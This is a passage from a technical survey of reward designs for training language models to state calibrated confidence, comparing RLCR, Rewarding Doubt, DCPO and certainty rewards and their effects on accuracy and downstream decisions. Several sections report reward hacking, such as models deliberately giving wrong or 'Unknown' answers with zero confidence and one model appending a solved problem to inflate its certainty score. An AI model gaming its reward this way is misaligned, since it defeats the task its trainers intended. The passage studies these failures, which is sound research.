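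The 7-billion-parameter model is much better suited because its accuracy on MATH-500 rose to similar levels with all three methods, from 58.2% to 73.8% with GRPO, 72.2% with Intuitor and 73.6% with TTRL. A large difference in ECE among the trained versions would therefore have to come mainly from differences in confidence. A researcher could sample each version repeatedly to measure how often its answers agree, ask it to state its confidence, and report ECE, Brier score, AUROC and mean confidence for both measures. Repeating this at several checkpoints would show whether the certainty-trained versions lose calibration before they lose accuracy.

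## The case for rewarding accurate confidence instead

Several groups have tried rewarding models for accurate confidence, instead of for high confidence or for correctness alone. The model answers and then writes the probability that its answer is correct. The training program checks the answer, and the reward depends partly on how close the probability was to the outcome. This reward acts on stated confidence and puts little direct pressure on token probabilities, so a model could state accurate probabilities while still giving its answer tokens probabilities near 1.

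### Three rewards for one answer

Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly 60% of the time and states a confidence of q. The table gives the average reward under three schemes.

| Stated confidence q | Reward equal to q | Correctness reward | Correctness minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
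| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The simplest certainty reward for stated confidence equals q, so it is highest at q = 1 however often the answer is wrong. The correctness reward is 0.60 at every q, so it gives the model no reason to correct an inflated number. The last reward peaks at q = 0.60, the true probability, and stating q = 1 instead lowers it by 0.16.

For an answer that is right with probability p, the last reward averages

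p² − (q − p)²

The first term grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The second penalises the distance between the stated and the true probability. Stating 100% still earns the maximum reward, but only if the answer is always right.

### Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced this method as Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The reward for a single response is

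a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, the right answer earns only 0.19 and the wrong one loses only 0.01.

A model gains nothing by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though its calibration would be perfect. The paper proves this in two steps. First, for any fixed answer, the choice of q affects only the Brier score, because the correctness term doesn't contain q. The Brier score is best on average when q equals p. Second, when the model states accurate confidence, its average reward is p², so it does best with the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is sure to be wrong earns 0, which is less than any answer with some chance of being right.

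The second step fails if the penalty for poor calibration is too large. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, S(q, 1) the penalty for stating q when the answer is right, and S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. With accurate confidence, the average reward is

W(p) = λp − p · S(p, 1) − (1 − p) · S(p, 0)

and for a proper scoring rule its slope simplifies to

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

If the slope is negative anywhere, the model can gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. For the Brier score, the bracket equals 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough to keep the slope from going negative. For the logarithmic score, the bracket equals ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0. No finite reward for correctness can offset that, which is why the proof requires a bounded score.

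The next table gives the average reward for an answer with accurate confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0 in every row, so a negative number means the model would get a higher reward with that answer instead.

| Reward | Right 30% of the time | Right 60% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
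| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier score alone, as a penalty | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

An experiment tested this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five unequal outcomes and had to either predict the next draw or answer −1 with zero confidence. Trained with the logarithmic version, the model answered −1 nearly every time. Its accuracy was zero, but its ECE and Brier score were perfect. With the RLCR reward, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02.

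#### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the two needed paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. The other set had 15,000 math problems. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what could be wrong with it, then gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

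| Training data and method | Same domain: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other domains: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1%, 0.39, 0.56 | 47.8%, 0.45, 0.53 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 |
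| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point in the training domain and greatly improved ECE. Stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC close to 0.7, compared with about chance level for the correctness-trained models. Outside the training domain, RLCR was still the best calibrated of the three, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is poor by ordinary standards. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question from another domain, the confidences for the different answers often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

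Prompting for more reflection can't replace the reward. Asking the correctness-trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

A separate classifier is a stronger baseline. The researchers trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, where it also ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR's advantage was larger when the methods were trained on mathematics and tested in other domains, with an ECE of 0.25 against the classifier's 0.33. RLCR also needs only one model.

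On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, though their ECE was 0.36. So correctness training hadn't destroyed the information about which answers to doubt, which was missing only from the confidence the model wrote. This doesn't hold everywhere, since the token probabilities had an AUROC of just 0.52 on mathematics.

### Training the number and leaving the answer alone

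Another way to keep a model from learning to give worse answers is to train only its stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) does this using the logarithmic score, with no separate reward for correctness. The model first generates an answer, which becomes part of the prompt. It then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and PPO updates the model only on those confidence tokens. Before rescaling, the reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence expressed as a probability. q is kept slightly away from 0 and 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

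The logarithmic score penalizes near-certainty in wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, raising the stated confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the average score by about 0.62 under the logarithmic score and 0.03 under the Brier score. When the reward covers the whole response, this heavier penalty gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and state near-zero confidence. The model can't do this if the answer is fixed.

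Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The probe had a slightly lower ECE of 0.019 but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.817.

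Calibration also improved on other models, though by less. ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.130 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.321 to 0.092 on Gemma 2 9B. Transfer to new subjects was mixed. Training the Llama model on TriviaQA lowered its ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was about the same after training (0.293) as before (0.282), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

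*Beyond Binary Rewards* includes two similar tests with the Brier score, starting from a model already trained on correctness. When the reward applied to the whole response, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and accuracy fell to zero. When it applied only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score was 0.24, the same as if the model had stated 62% confidence for every answer. Keeping the answers fixed protects accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns which ones are likely to be wrong.

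### Which rewards encourage both accuracy and calibration

The Brier score is one of many possible choices. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage a model both to answer as well as it can and to state accurate confidence. They let the reward for a right answer, f(q), and for a wrong one, g(q), be any smooth functions of the stated confidence. Their main theorem comes down to three conditions:

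1. A single function w(q) determines both slopes, with f′(q) = (1 − q) · w(q) and g′(q) = −q · w(q).
2. w(q) is never negative.
3. As q approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honesty pay. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward changes with q at the rate

p · f′(q) + (1 − p) · g′(q) = w(q) · (p − q)

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. The third condition stops the model from answering wrongly on purpose. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, it does so at every confidence, because f never falls and g never rises as q increases. RLCR meets all the conditions, with w(q) = 2. A plain correctness reward meets them only weakly, with w(q) = 0, because it doesn't depend on the stated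 confidence.

Tan and colleagues connect this to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for scoring quizzes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold announced in advance. Answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than t confident. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answers that are right 75% of the time score 0 on average.

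A grader can use a stated confidence q to score many such quizzes at once, submitting the answer wherever the threshold is below q. Adding up the scores over all thresholds gives a reward that meets the three conditions. The RLCR reward equals the average score when the threshold is random and low thresholds are more likely than high ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also tried a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining, and the resulting model was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA. The single threshold helps explain this result, because it only teaches the model whether its confidence is above or below 50%.

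#### When models answer wrongly on purpose

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the logarithmic version of RLCR did little harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% instead of 62.1%. The loophole did more harm when Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a similar version of HotpotQA with missing sources. The table gives accuracy in percent on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
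|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, because under that reward a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero under each of the last two rewards. On another mathematics set, the doubled penalty barely lowered accuracy, so a flawed reward doesn't always cause visible harm.

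#### Accurate confidence in theory and in training

Many rewards meet the three conditions, and in theory they all have the same optimum. They differ in how much they penalise errors in each direction. Tan and colleagues ordered eight of them from those that penalise overconfidence less to those that penalise underconfidence less. After training, the models' errors generally followed that order. A model at the optimum would be calibrated under any of these rewards except the one for correctness alone, so the trained models must not have reached it.

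The choice of reward may also affect how much a model learns from hard problems. Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one given with the same stated confidence, q. If a model has learned to state 10% confidence on hard problems, solving one earns it only 0.20 more than failing, compared with 1 more under a correctness reward. The table shows this difference, calculated from each reward's formula, and accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems. It lists the rewards from most to least lenient towards overconfidence.

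| Reward | Gain from being right at 10% confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 53.1% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 52.6% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 53.2% |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.25 | 52.1% |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 51.1% |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.17 | 51.9% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 49.5% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.11 | 33.1% |

Accuracy tends to be lower where the gain is smaller, and the last reward did serious damage even though it meets every condition for encouraging accuracy. The other differences are only a few points and could be noise. The pattern doesn't appear on the easier mathematics set, where Underconfidence-4 had the highest accuracy. Still, the DeepMath result shows that having the right incentives at the optimum doesn't ensure that training reaches that optimum.

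### Whether calibration has to cost accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict during training and that a single combined reward is therefore the wrong design. Their method is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). They trained Qwen3-8B, with extended thinking switched off, on a large set of mathematics problems. The table shows averages across five competition benchmarks.

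| Method and kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Before training, stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| Correctness reward (GRPO), token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Correctness reward (GRPO), stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR, stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO, stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

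#### How overconfident the correctness reward made the model

Ma and colleagues conclude that correctness training makes overconfidence worse, citing a rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 for token-probability confidence. But for stated confidence, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The GRPO model's figures are also inconsistent. Its PCE is 0.362 and its ECE is 0.248, but PCE can't exceed ECE because it counts only some of the gaps that make up ECE.

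ECE and accuracy give a more reliable picture. Assuming the model was overconfident at every level, its mean stated confidence rose 4.7 points, from 89.9% to 94.6%, while its accuracy rose 11 points. However, stated confidence became less useful for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532.

The paper also reports that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Mean confidence on the answers in its AIME 2024 results can't have been that high, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. With a token-probability ECE of 0.370 and accuracy of 42.5%, mean confidence was at most 0.795. The reported rise is believable, but its size is uncertain.

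Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the overconfidence. They claim that a model which maximises a correctness reward ends up giving all its probability to a single right response. Their proof shows only that such a model gives no probability to wrong responses, so it can still spread its probability over many right ones. They add that such confidence can carry over to unfamiliar questions, where the model may be wrong.

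#### The conflict between the two objectives

The central theoretical claim concerns gradients, the directions in which small changes to the model improve each objective. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to a response. The calibration loss ℓ compares the model's average confidence with its accuracy. Ma and colleagues derive that, under a natural measure of distance between models, the product of the two gradients is

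−(∂ℓ/∂confidence) · Cov(R, φ)

For an overconfident model, the derivative is positive because more confidence increases the loss. If right responses also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive too, so the product is negative and the two objectives conflict. Making right responses more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high, while lowering it makes confident responses less likely, and those are more often right.

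However, the derivation treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient, even though the loss compares confidence with accuracy and accuracy changes during training. Suppose a model is right half the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 above its accuracy. If training turns a tenth of all its responses from wrong to right, accuracy rises to 0.60, mean confidence rises to only 0.91, and the gap shrinks to 0.31.

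Each added point of accuracy raises mean confidence by at most one point, because the average confidence of right and wrong responses can't differ by more than 1. For any loss that depends on the size of the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, better accuracy therefore improves calibration or leaves it unchanged, so the conflict between them disappears. The proof applies only to an update that treats accuracy as a constant.

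It doesn't describe RLCR well either, because RLCR scores each response against its own outcome rather than against the average. A correct response always gets a reward between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so a wrong response never gets a higher reward than a correct one. If RLCR reduces accuracy, the cause is probably something else, such as the weak reward for solving problems at low confidence or the noise that calibration adds to the reward.

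#### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

The experiments support separating the objectives better than the proof does. In DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based only on calibration. The confidence reward is

−|q − target|, with target = ½ · (share of the group that is right) + ½ · (1 if this response is right, otherwise 0)

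On average, DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and about equally well calibrated. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness training and lowered average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. DCPO also kept most or all of the accuracy gained from correctness training when applied to Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

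How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the comparison. It was 3.9 points less accurate than the GRPO model, but merely asking that model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, which left RLCR only 0.9 points behind on average. The loss was larger on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 32.8%, although that benchmark has only thirty problems.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. If a model gets a question right on 60% of its attempts and can't tell which ones, the confidence target in a large group is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average penalty is 0.24 for stating the accurate 0.6, but only 0.20 for stating 0.8. For a question the model gets right 40% of the time, the reward favours stating 0.2, so DCPO can encourage both overconfidence and underconfidence.

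A target based only on the group's accuracy would largely remove this bias, and Ma and colleagues tried it. On MATH-500, where accuracy was about 90%, it lowered ECE from 0.049 to 0.038. On AIME 2025, where accuracy was around 30%, it raised ECE from 0.130 to 0.433. One possible explanation for the increase is that the standard version's bias towards low numbers on hard questions cancels some of the model's overconfidence on them. If so, the standard version's good average calibration depends partly on two errors offsetting each other, and might not hold for a different model or benchmark.

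### Confidence values the model never tries

All these methods train the model on its own samples, so reinforcement learning can make a confidence value more likely only after the model has written it. If a model states a confidence below 90% in one response out of a hundred, a group of eight responses has only about an 8% chance of including such a response, and a group of 32 has about a 28% chance. In the other groups, every response states at least 90%, so the reward can only favor some high values over others.

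Even when the model states a better confidence, a single reward for the whole response makes the improvement hard to detect. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.70 instead of 0.95 raises the RLCR reward by 0.11 on average. At 0.95 confidence, the reward is 1.9 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. The update therefore depends mostly on whether the sampled answer was right, and the model needs many samples to learn that the lower confidence was better. DCPO reduces this problem by giving the confidence tokens their own reward.

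One would expect a narrow starting range to produce the nearly constant confidence described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*. The results in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also vary widely with the starting model. RLCR ended with an ECE of 0.03 from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.09 from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, but 0.23 from Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC reached only 0.58. To explain why training only the analysis and the number did worse than RLCR, the researchers suggest that a model already trained on correctness may be a poor starting point because its outputs have become less varied. This could also apply to Qwen3-8B, though they didn't test it.

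This would matter for certainty rewards too, because a model trained for hundreds of steps to be more certain may have few hesitant responses left to reinforce. It is unknown whether this extends to the confidence it states as a number, since the certainty rewards compared earlier act on token probabilities or agreement.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is one remedy. For the mathematics model, the researchers took 500 of the base model's solutions, had the much larger DeepSeek-R1 analyze the weak points of each, and fine-tuned the model on the result. RLCR then reached an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.67, and ECE in other domains fell from 0.25 to 0.18. But accuracy in those domains dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary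 numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the confidence stated in a model's responses with estimates from a probe, then fine-tune on the edited text. This avoids the dependence on sampled numbers. They also cite evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, a calibration reward has to change what the number measures as well as how high it is.

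### Dividing by the standard deviation

The choice of algorithm can undo a well-designed reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that GRPO produced extreme forecasts with the logarithmic score because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A bounded score, such as the Brier score, doesn't prevent this. Suppose two responses state 0.90 and 0.95, as in the earlier example, for an answer that is right 90% of the time. Under the Brier score, the 0.95 response scores 0.0075 higher than the other when the answer is right and 0.0925 lower when it is wrong. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences count equally, so training still favours the overconfident response, which scores higher 90% of the time.

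Most of the methods in this section avoid the division. *Beyond Binary Rewards* removed it from GRPO, explaining that this might help on extremely miscalibrated examples. Tan and colleagues also trained without it, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues used PPO. None of them compared otherwise identical runs with and without the division, so their good results don't show how much it matters for a combined reward.

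This division may explain a disagreement about RLCR. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the trained model used the whole range of confidence values on HotpotQA, while in Ma and colleagues' version, its stated confidence collapsed towards extreme values. Ma and colleagues include the division in their description of GRPO, and if they also kept it for RLCR, we would expect extreme values. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a possibility.

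Ma and colleagues keep the division for DCPO's confidence reward, but including the group's accuracy in the target weakens the distortion. If the two responses above are in a group of eight and are scored only against the share of the group that is right, the stated 0.95 is closer than 0.90 only when all eight answers are right. That happens 43% of the time, so the accurate 0.90 scores better more often. By default, DCPO also blends in each response's own outcome, which brings back some of the distortion.

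### The correct answers these rewards need

Every reward in this section compares stated confidence with whether the answer was right, so training requires a way to check each answer. RLCR used 20,000 questions with known answers in one experiment and 15,000 in the other. For mathematics, the researchers kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors could make training unstable. Such errors can also distort the model's stated confidence. If the grader rejects one right answer in ten, the reward is highest when the model states 90% for answers it always gets right. DCPO's group accuracy needs only the labels already used for correctness training.

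Where correct answers are available, adding a calibration term to the correctness reward has little downside and usually makes the model's stated confidence much better calibrated. Certainty rewards are meant for problems where nobody has the answers, so a proper scoring rule has no outcome to compare with the confidence. The model's own majority answer could be used in place of the correct one, but the model would then learn to predict how often it agrees with itself, which can be close to 100% even when it is wrong.

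## What inflated confidence does to decisions that rely on it

An application might accept any answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 and send the rest to a person. On the earlier questions, where a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the application accepts nothing before training. Training on a fixed certainty reward with β = 0.2 raises the likelier answer's probability to 0.92, so the application then accepts about 92% of the samples. Of those, 40% are wrong, although a confidence of 0.92 implies that only 8% would be.

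The same training would not harm other uses of confidence. If the application instead sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest confidence, it would choose the same answer before and after training.

### Ranking and level

Some decisions depend only on how a model's confidence levels rank against each other, so only the ranking has to be right. When a decision depends on how confidence compares with a fixed number, a cost or another model's confidence, the levels themselves must also be accurate.

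| Decision | What it compares | Effect of raising every confidence while keeping the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the surest of several answers | Answers to one question | None |
| Keep the surest tenth of the solutions | Answers to one question | None |
| Send the hundred least certain questions to a person | Different questions | None |
| Accept answers above 0.9 | Confidence and a fixed number | Accepts more wrong answers |
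| Stop sampling once confidence is high enough | Confidence and a fixed number | Stops sooner |
| Act when the expected gain is positive | Confidence and costs | Acts too often |
| Use the more confident of two models | Two models' confidences | Favours the inflated model |

Suppose an application gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one. It should then act only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. If a model is right 60% of the time and its confidence is 0.6, the application correctly does nothing. If the model's confidence is inflated to 0.92, the application acts, with a calculated average gain of 0.60 per answer but an actual average loss of 1.00. Inflated confidence can also lead a program to choose the less accurate model. If a second model is right 70% of the time and has a confidence of 0.70, a program that always uses the more confident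 model will choose the first one.

Confidence scores can also rank questions by difficulty without ranking the answers to each question. A model could give all its answers to an easy problem a confidence of 0.9 and all its answers to a hard one 0.5. These scores would help someone decide which problem to check, but not which answer to choose.

If a model's confidence is inflated but still ranks its answers in the same order, the inflation is fairly easy to deal with. Someone with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can raise the confidence threshold for accepting an answer until few enough of the accepted answers are wrong. This stops working once confidence is so close to 1 that right and wrong answers tie. The next table shows three equally common kinds of question, each with two possible answers, on which the model starts out calibrated. Confidence in the more likely answer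 is rounded to two decimals.

| Accuracy of the likelier answer | Confidence before training | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before training, a user who tolerates 5% errors can accept the third of the answers that have a confidence of 0.95. After training with β = 0.2, 12.5% of the answers with a confidence of 1.00 are wrong, so no confidence threshold keeps errors within 5%. The AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.68 with β = 0.2, and to 0.50 with β = 0.05.

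The unrounded probabilities are still in the right order. With β = 0.2, they are 0.9998 for the second kind of question and 0.99999998 for the third. But a stated percentage rarely has that many digits, and sampling the model 64 times would nearly always produce 64 identical answers for either kind of question.

### Choosing among answers to one question

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses and one is chosen by its score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed self-certainty as that score in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, months before they worked on Intuitor, which uses it as a training reward. They sampled 64 responses per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On fairly hard MATH problems, right responses had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. Perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens actually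 written, didn't separate them clearly and tended to favour responses that never reached an answer.

Self-certainty was still not good enough to use alone on problems with a clear final answer, where picking the most certain response was less accurate than a majority vote. Kang and colleagues warn that a few responses with spuriously high scores can skew the selection. Their remedy combines the two methods. It ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r

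(N − r + 1)^p

votes for its answer. Suppose five responses, from most to least certain, give the answers A, B, B, C and C. With p = 0 this is an ordinary vote, and B and C tie. With p = 1 the responses have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so B wins with 7. With p = 3, A wins by 125 to 91 because the most certain response outweighs the next two together. The rule uses ranks because the sum of raw scores would depend on their scale, so a general rise in self-certainty wouldn't affect it.

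Best-of-N selection would suffer if training raised self-certainty mainly in bad responses. Kang and colleagues selected among responses from a model that hadn't been trained to raise its self-certainty. Training on that score rewards raising it, and in the frozen-scorer run Intuitor learned to append a solved problem, producing the kind of response that best-of-N would pick. Intuitor's self-certainty separates right from wrong answers better, but this doesn't show that it helps choose among answers to the same problem. Zhao and colleagues pooled responses from all of MATH500, so the better separation could come from lower certainty on hard problems. Their benchmark scores don't test selection either, because they used greedy decoding, which gives one response per problem.

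Certainty training can also reduce the benefit of choosing among several samples. In the two-answer case, choosing the most probable of eight samples adds eight points of accuracy before training but only two after training with β = 0.2, because the trained model already tends to produce the answer that would be chosen.

#### Keeping the surest solutions

Another way to select an answer is to discard the least confident solutions and take a vote among the rest. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 512 solutions per problem, kept either the most confident 90% or the most confident 10%, and weighted each remaining vote by confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent, with confidence averaged over each solution's last 2,048 tokens. HMMT25 and AIME25 are mathematics competitions.

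| Model and test | One solution | Majority of 512 | Surest 90% | Surest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT25 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

Keeping only the most confident tenth of solutions did better than a plain majority vote in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, though twice by only 0.1 points, and worse in the other three. HMMT25 has thirty problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's loss there amounts to about one problem and DeepSeek-8B's gain to about four. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on so few solutions risks wrong answers if the model is biased. When the model is most confident in a wrong answer, the filter removes solutions with other answers that might have outvoted it.

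The cut-off is a percentile within each problem, so a uniform rise in confidence would not change which solutions are kept. But the filter depends on confidence varying within a solution. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence over the whole text changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and the useful signal came from shorter stretches. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply around repeated words such as "wait" and "however", and that errors often follow. Certainty rewards seem to suppress similar transition words, and a model trained to stop writing them might make the same errors without the drop in confidence that exposes them. This is a guess, since Fu and colleagues used existing reasoning models and did not train any.

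### Deciding when to stop sampling

Fu and colleagues also have a version that saves computation, generating up to 84.7% fewer tokens than full sampling. It abandons a solution partway through if confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 initial solutions to the same problem, and it stops sampling once the leading answer's share of the weighted vote reaches a fixed level. The first rule only needs confidence to rank solutions correctly, but the second depends on how much they agree, so a model whose solutions agree more often than their accuracy warrants would stop sampling sooner.

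Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, base the stopping decision on stated confidence. Each response includes a score from 1 to 10. The method, Confidence-based Adaptive Test Time Scaling (CAS), adds up the scores for each answer and divides by 10, which gives a total c₁ for the leading answer and c₂ for the runner-up. It then computes

∫₀^0.5 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀¹ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx

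and stops when the result passes a chosen threshold. The result approaches 1 as the leader pulls away.

If all the responses so far agree, c₂ is zero and the expression simplifies to 1 − 0.5^(c₁ + 1). With an illustrative threshold of 0.95, sampling stops after twelve identical answers if the model's stated confidence is 3 out of 10, after seven if it is 5, and after four if it is 10. Hard questions therefore get more samples, as long as the model's stated confidence is lower on them.

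If a model always states a confidence of 10, c₁ and c₂ become plain vote counts, and the rule is the same as in Adaptive-Consistency, the earlier method on which CAS builds. Inflated stated confidence would therefore remove the advantage of CAS without making it worse than counting votes. Yang and colleagues found something similar with their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Its stated confidence was poorly calibrated, and CAS did little better than Adaptive-Consistency.

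They then trained the model with a reward for both correctness and calibration. CAS matched the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote with an average of 10.9 samples on familiar tasks and 5.2 on unfamiliar text tasks, compared with 13.7 and 12.9 for Adaptive-Consistency. Using confidence to decide when to stop put the extra samples where they helped. On the text tasks, questions that stopped within four samples would have gained less than 0.2 points from 64, while accuracy on the others rose from 49.0% to 54.5%. The savings are somewhat optimistic, though, because the researchers adjusted each method's threshold until its accuracy matched the majority vote, which requires correct answers.

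Yang and colleagues also trained a model on correctness alone. On familiar tasks its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.514, barely better than chance, but they didn't test CAS on this model or train any model on certainty. Falling back on vote counts would be a weaker safeguard with a majority-agreement reward, because that reward inflates the counts too. In the two-answer case, training raises the chance that the first four samples agree from 16% to 71%. Stopping early loses little accuracy there, since even 64 samples would settle on the more likely answer, but the application can no longer use the vote counts to identify questions that need a stronger model or a person.

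### Answering only when the risk is low enough

In selective answering, a user sets a tolerated error rate, and the system chooses a confidence threshold that lets it answer as many questions as it can without exceeding that rate. The share it answers is its coverage. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and measured coverage at a tolerated error rate of 5%. The confidence is the number the model states, except in one method that uses a separate classifier.

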